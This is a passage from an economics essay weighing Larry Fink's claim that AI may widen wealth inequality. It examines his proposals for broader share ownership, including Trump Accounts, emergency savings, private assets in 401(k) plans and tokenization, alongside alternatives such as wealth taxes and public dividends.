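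But access to AI at work is uneven. The Washington Times (2026), citing another Federal Reserve survey, reported that one in four American workers used generative AI on the job in 2025, and that those with graduate degrees were more than four times as likely to use it as those with only a high school diploma. Bove cites a wage premium of up to 43% for jobs that require AI skills. Employers may also hire fewer support agents as the agents become more productive. The IMF economists' model shows that narrower wage gaps don't necessarily narrow wealth gaps.

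Competition is a more serious objection to Fink, because it undermines his claim that much of the value goes to companies and their owners. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. Customers got nearly all of the rest through lower prices and better products. AI companies are already passing on some of their gains. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue growth in one quarter, and millions of people used Character.AI for free while its investors paid for the chips.

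Cheap AI services are particularly valuable to people who could never have afforded to pay a person for the same help. For example, a free chatbot that explains a tenancy agreement is worth much more to someone facing eviction without a lawyer than to someone who has one.

However, Nordhaus's result is compatible with Fink's conclusion. Two percent of a very large sum, divided among a few thousand founders and big shareholders, can still widen the wealth gap, because the other 98% improves customers' lives without adding to anyone's net worth. Whether that should worry people depends on what they dislike about inequality. Cheap services help a lot with poverty, but hardly at all with unequal political power or being outbid for a house.

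Bankruptcies also destroy the wealth of owners. The one or two that Fink predicted would barely change the wealth statistics, since the collapse of a neocloud worth $50 billion would cost the richest tenth less than 0.1% of the value of their shares. A general crash would destroy far more. Americans lost about $3 trillion of wealth in one week of the November sell-off, according to Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026). If that loss was divided in proportion to share ownership, the richest tenth lost $2.6 trillion, or about $197,000 per household, and the poorest half lost $33 billion, or about $490 per household.

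A crash like this narrows the wealth gap, but poorer families gain nothing from it and may be hurt by what follows. Econbrowser estimates that losing $3 trillion would reduce consumer spending by about $80 billion a year, a small share of the $22.5 trillion consumers spend. A deeper slump would cost jobs, and a full-time worker on median pay would lose more than $490 in three days out of work. It could also bring down house prices, which matter far more to the bottom half than share prices do. Beren notes that the housing crash of the late 2000s almost wiped out that group's net worth.

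## Would wider share ownership close the gap?

Fink wants to narrow the wealth gap by turning more people into owners, whereas a crash narrows it by making rich people poorer. In his annual letter, he supports five ways of widening ownership. Three of them, emergency savings accounts, investment accounts for children and a new fund for Social Security, could help people with little money. The other two, private assets in retirement plans and tokenization, would mostly give more investment choices to people who already save.

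### Emergency savings

Fink partly concedes the main objection to his argument, which is that many of the 40% of Americans with no money in the capital markets need everything they earn for rent and food. He cites a BlackRock survey in which a third of Americans didn't have $500 for an emergency such as a car repair. In 2025 a record number of workers dealt with emergencies by taking money out of their 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer.

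His first remedy is therefore a plain savings account for emergencies, attached to a worker's retirement plan. Workers can put in up to $2,500, adjusted for inflation, and withdraw the money without a penalty. Their employer can also contribute. Someone with $1,500 saved can pay for a car repair without having to sell shares, perhaps during a market crash.

According to BlackRock research that Fink cites, people who had emergency savings were over 70% more likely to pay into a retirement plan. That figure probably overstates the effect of emergency savings accounts, because people who can afford to save for emergencies can also more easily save for retirement. Congress has allowed employers to offer these accounts since 2024 but doesn't require them to, and people without a workplace retirement plan can't use them.

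### Accounts for children

On July 4, 2026, the US government launched Trump Accounts, which invest money for children, mostly in low-fee index funds. The government pays $1,000 into the account of each eligible child born from 2025 to 2028, but only if a parent asks for it.

By December there were nearly 70 million accounts, because the Treasury had opened most of them automatically. Only about 1.7 million children, roughly a quarter of those eligible, had received the $1,000, according to a Wall Street Journal estimate reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026). In a September survey, 55% of eligible parents knew about the accounts and 5% had opened one. The government could reach many of the rest by paying the $1,000 without waiting for a request. Maine's Alfond Grant, a similar program, enrolled only about 40% of children when parents had to sign them up.

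More than 27 million accounts held over $9 billion on December 1, an average of about $330 each. Much of the private money comes from Michael and Susan Dell, who pledged $250 to each of up to 25 million children aged 10 and under in ZIP codes where the median household income is below $150,000 (Tronco, *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account*, 2026). BlackRock has promised to match the government's $1,000 for the children of its American employees, according to 401(k) Specialist's *Rise of AI Could Widen Wealth Gap Unless Investing Access Expands* (2026).

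The accounts could also widen the gap, because families can add up to $5,000 a year. At a 7% return, a child whose parents contribute the maximum every year would have about $173,000 at 18, while a child who gets only the government's $1,000 would have $3,380. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that 86% of participants came from families earning less than $200,000 (Bramwell, 2026, *7 Million Trump Accounts Have Been Opened, Administration Says*). Around 85% of all American households earn less than that, so the figure doesn't show that the program favors poorer families.

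### What small savings can do in 18 years

The table compares a $1,000 deposit at birth, a household that saves $100 a month and a household that already has $1 million. A 3% return represents a savings account. Financial planners who spoke to Fortune assumed a 7% annual return for Trump Accounts, while the government's calculator uses more than 10%. The figures do not account for tax or inflation.

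| | Paid in | After 18 years at 3% | At 7% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 at birth | $1,000 | $1,702 | $3,380 | $5,560 |
| $100 a month | $21,600 | $28,482 | $42,092 | $57,184 |
| $1 million already held | $1,000,000 | $1.70 million | $3.38 million | $5.56 million |

By investing at 7%, the household that saves $100 a month ends up with about $13,600 more than it would have in a savings account, which is a good reason to follow Fink's advice. But the rich household gains $2.38 million over the same period without adding any money, so the gap between them grows from $1 million to $3.34 million. A higher return widens it further.

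To stop the gap from growing, the household that starts with nothing would have to save about $5,650 a month, which equals the first month's return on $1 million. The median American household earns around $7,000 a month before tax.

New savers may even help existing shareholders first. Fink praises Japan for raising the limits on its tax-advantaged investment accounts, which brought in nearly ten million new investors while the main share index rose from about 28,000 to over 50,000. A weak yen and corporate reforms also helped Japanese shares. But if the new savers did push up prices, the biggest gains went to people who already owned a lot of shares.

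### A fund beside Social Security

Social Security, the American public pension, pays retirees mainly from current workers' payroll taxes. Its retirement trust fund holds government bonds and can pay full benefits only until late 2032. After that, the fund's income would cover 78% of benefits.

Senators Bill Cassidy, a Republican, and Tim Kaine, a Democrat, want the government to invest about $1.5 trillion in a separate fund of stocks and bonds for 75 years. In the meantime, the Treasury would cover the shortfall in Social Security benefits. The fund would later repay the Treasury and supplement payroll tax revenue. Cassidy says the gains could eventually cover up to 70% of Social Security's unfunded obligations (Blake, 2026, *What Trump-Backed $1.5T Plan Could Mean for Social Security Recipients*).

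The plan has advanced since Fink's letter. Cassidy said after the November midterms that President Trump was "all on board", and Trump told the Treasury to help, as Blake (2026) reported in *Social Security update*. Cassidy thinks he can get the 60 votes he needs in the Senate, but Congress has not passed the bill.

Because the government would borrow the $1.5 trillion, the plan works only if the investments earn more than the interest on the debt. If the government borrowed at 4.5%, inflation averaged 2.5% and the fund earned 7%, the fund could repay the original loan with interest after 75 years and have about $31 trillion left in today's money. At a 5% return, it would have less than $3 trillion left, and at 4% it couldn't repay the loan. In every case, it would still owe the Treasury for decades of benefits. Past returns make this a reasonable bet, but taxpayers would bear the loss if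 it failed.

This is the only one of Fink's five remedies that would reach people with nothing to invest without requiring anything of them. It would protect their pensions from cuts, but they would not own anything they could sell or leave to their children, so the usual measures of wealth would hardly change.

### Private assets in 401(k) plans

Americans have roughly $12 trillion in 401(k) plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Rule for More Crypto, Private Equity in 401(k)s Advances* (2026). Most of it is in funds of listed shares and bonds. Employers choose which funds to offer and can already include private equity, private credit or infrastructure, but many fear that workers will sue them if those investments do badly.

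On March 31, the Labor Department proposed protecting employers who properly consider performance, fees, valuation, benchmarks, complexity and how easily savers could get their money out. The White House received the final version for review on November 5 but had not released it by November 9, according to *The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026). *Alternatives gain traction in 401(k) plans as DOL rules open the door* (Randall, 2026) describes a survey in which 44% of employers wanted to learn more about alternative investments and many were confused about the fees.

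Fink argues that private assets would spread savers' risks and could raise their returns, and that traditional pension funds already own them. Angela Antonelli of Georgetown University also supports the rule in *Should you fear private market assets in your 401(k)?* (Antonelli, 2026). The evidence on returns is mixed. In *401(k) Plan Investments*, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reviewed research on private equity. Some papers found that private equity funds had beaten listed shares, and others found that they had done worse after allowing for fees or risk.

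Fees can take a large part of any gain. If the household saving $100 a month earned 7% a year before fees, it would have about $42,100 after 18 years with no fees, or about $38,100 with a 1% annual fee.

Another drawback of private credit for Fink's purposes is that lenders don't share in a borrower's growth. Suppose a retirement fund lends $1,000 to a neocloud at 10% interest. If the neocloud thrives, the fund gets $100 a year, no matter how much the shares rise. If it goes bankrupt, the fund may recover only $600. Workers would take on the risk of AI bankruptcies without the gains Fink wants them to share.

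Because private loans rarely trade, their reported value can also be wrong. Suppose a fund reports that its loans are worth $1 billion when they are worth $900 million. If savers who own a fifth of the fund withdraw at the reported value, they take $200 million. The remaining savers own loans reported at $800 million but worth only $700 million, so they have lost 12.5% instead of 10%. Everyone therefore has a reason to withdraw first. Withdrawal limits prevent the rush, but in a retirement plan they could stop someone who has just lost a job from taking out their savings.

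Fink would put private assets inside professionally managed target-date funds, which hold a mix of investments and shift toward safer ones as a worker nears retirement. If private assets were only 5% or 10% of the mix, the fund could sell other investments to pay people who leave. This mostly solves the problem of getting money out, but the manager still has to guess what the private loans are worth.

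Hoffman (2026) reported in *BlackRock CEO on paying for ‘America First’* that Bessent worried individual accounts might become a "dumping ground" for assets Wall Street couldn't easily sell. Hoffman noted that small investors were already rushing to take money out of private markets, which Fink did not mention in his letter.

### Tokenization

Tokenization means recording ownership of an asset on a shared digital ledger so that people can trade it in small pieces. Fink imagines a digital wallet on a phone that holds cash, bonds and index funds alongside fractions of infrastructure and private credit funds. He and BlackRock's Rob Goldstein think the technology is about as developed as the internet was in 1996.

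Fink's main example is India, where about a billion people can pay by phone. BlackRock's joint venture with Ambani's Reliance Group gained more than a million investors there in less than a year. But Fink acknowledges that India's payment system isn't built on blockchain, so this success is better evidence for good phone apps and cheap funds than for tokenization.

Tokenization could make trading faster and cheaper, especially in countries with bad brokers. American brokers already sell fractions of shares for a few dollars, so high minimums don't keep poorer Americans from owning an index fund. Tokenizing a private asset, such as a building or a loan, can let people trade the token all day, but it doesn't make the asset itself easier to sell. In a panic, the token's price could fall well below the asset's value.

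### How much an AI failure would cost a small saver

Anyone who follows Fink's advice and invests in AI's growth will also own some of the companies he expects to fail. A broad index fund limits the loss from any one failure. Suppose the companies in an index are worth $60 trillion in total, and one of them, a neocloud worth $50 billion, goes bankrupt. A saver with $10,000 in the fund loses about $8, while someone with $10,000 in the neocloud's shares probably loses all of it.

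An index fund offers much less protection against a general fall in AI shares. *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?* (Greenberg, 2026) put the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 at a record 43% in July. *It's a Concentrated World* (Carlson, 2026) put it at almost 40% by September, up from 17% in 2015. With a 40% share, a $10,000 investment in the fund would lose $2,000 if those ten companies lost half their value and nothing else changed.

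Carlson thinks investors shouldn't panic. Other countries' share indexes are even more concentrated, and research by Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan found above-average returns on the S&P 500 when concentration was rising. But it also found below-average returns when concentration was falling, as it would if the biggest AI companies slumped. Savers could buy a fund that holds equal amounts of all 500 companies, but they would get less of any gains from AI.

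The timing of a crash matters as much as its size. In the Bank of England's AI scenario, American shares fall by 45%. The household saving $100 a month would lose about $560 if this happened at the end of its first year, and could then buy shares cheaply for 17 years. If it happened at the end of year 18, the household's $42,092 would fall to about $23,150, less than it would have had in a savings account.

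### Buying shares in the labs

Small investors missed the leading AI labs' fastest growth partly because American rules largely limit sales of private companies' shares to people with high incomes or more than $1 million of wealth outside their homes. Companies can also raise so much from big investors that they can wait many years before listing. Hoffman pointed out that Anthropic was worth as much at five years old as Google was at 15 or Amazon at 22, long after those two had gone public. David Schwimmer, the chief executive of the London Stock Exchange Group, told Semafor that those early gains were "gone".

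Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after the largest share offering in history, with up to 20% set aside for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Individual investors could already buy into frontier AI through Alphabet and Meta, which have been public for years, and through SpaceX, which owns xAI and had listed before Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale* (Randall, 2026) describes the offering as their first chance to do so, which is true only of a company devoted to frontier AI.

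Anthropic's share offering gave individual investors only a limited opportunity. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the shares were offered at $83 and first traded at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed just above $97, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. People who got shares at the offer price were up 17% by the close, but those who bought at the opening price were down about 13%. If Anthropic raised the nearly $70 billion it had expected, individual investors could have bought at most $14 billion of shares at the offer price, or about 1% of the company.

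Those investors bought at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. For their money to grow tenfold, Anthropic would have to be worth $15 trillion. Investors in 2023 bought at a valuation of about $4 billion. An analyst quoted in *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) called small investors' money "less sensitive to price", which suggests they may overpay.

People who never choose to buy Anthropic shares will probably end up owning some anyway, because index funds and 401(k) plans will add them over time, as Revell (2026) explains in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*. This is the kind of wider ownership Fink wants, but it also means that a leading lab's failure could cost ordinary savers more than a neocloud's. If Anthropic were 3% of an index, its collapse would cost a saver with $10,000 in it about $300. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares.

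### Taxes, public dividends and pay

In his letter, Fink says little about remedies that would take money or bargaining power from existing owners. The economist Thomas Piketty proposed a yearly tax on large fortunes in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), and Gabriel Zucman has since argued for a minimum tax on billionaires equal to 2% of their wealth. A $1 billion fortune growing at 7% a year reaches $3.38 billion in 18 years, or $2.35 billion with a 2% tax each year.

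A wealth tax slows the growth of the largest fortunes, and the government can spend the money on people who own nothing. But private companies are hard to value, founders might have to sell shares to pay, and rich people can move abroad. The OECD counted 12 member countries with wealth taxes in 1990 and four in 2017. Opponents also argue that the tax would discourage people from building companies.

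A public wealth fund could instead give everyone an income from shares. Alaska has invested part of its oil money since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend, about $1,700 in 2024. Matt Bruenig of the People's Policy Project has proposed a national version. In a 2021 essay, Sam Altman suggested a fund for all adult citizens, financed by a tax on land and a yearly payment from large companies of 2.5% of their market value, made in shares.

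This would meet the objection about the 40% better than any account could, because nobody would need savings to take part. But paying every American $1,000 a year would take about $340 billion, which would require a fund of $8.5 trillion if it could safely pay out 4% of its value each year. A fund the size of Cassidy and Kaine's would pay each person about $176 a year. Politicians might also raid the fund or use its shareholder votes to influence companies. Alaska's legislature has repeatedly paid smaller dividends than the original formula required. The common worry that dividends would discourage people from working seems exaggerated, since the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend had not reduced overall employment.

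Higher pay would help people sooner. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $17 an hour. Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson have argued for taxing labor and machinery more equally, so that employers have less reason to replace workers. If employees' share of national income rose by one percentage point, the average employee would get about $2,000 more a year. Investing that $2,000 every year at a 7% return would produce about $70,000 after 18 years, so higher pay would also make Fink's advice easier to follow.

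The main objection to raising wages is that it gives employers more reason to replace workers, particularly as AI improves. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty but eliminate 1.4 million jobs. Higher wages also do nothing for people without work. Fink prefers training, and the BlackRock Foundation is spending $100 million to help 50,000 people in the skilled trades. Electricians who build data centers can earn well, but that is a small group in a country with about 160 million workers.

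A public dividend or higher pay would do more than another investment account for people with no money to spare. Fink's remedies are better suited to people in the middle, who have some savings but keep them in cash.

### What BlackRock would earn

Fink concedes that his job shapes his views, and he writes openly in his letter about the business opportunity. BlackRock manages over $600 billion in target-date funds. It also owns Preqin, and Fink expects employers to need Preqin's data on private markets if 401(k) plans open up to those markets. BlackRock runs the world's largest tokenized fund and manages $65 billion of reserves for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value. He thinks digital assets could bring in $500 million a year within five years.

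BlackRock stands to gain much more from some remedies than from others. Emergency accounts would earn it almost nothing directly. The law limits fees on Trump Account funds to 0.1% a year, so the $9 billion in them can earn all fund managers combined at most $9 million a year. The whole $1.5 trillion Social Security fund would bring in $450 million a year at an index fund's fee of 0.03%.

If 5% of the money in 401(k) plans moved into private-asset funds charging 1%, managers would earn $6 billion a year in fees, compared with $180 million if the same money were in index funds charging 0.03%. BlackRock would earn $600 million a year if it won a tenth of that business. It therefore has the most to gain from adding private assets to retirement plans. Adding them would do very little for the 40% of Americans who have no investments.
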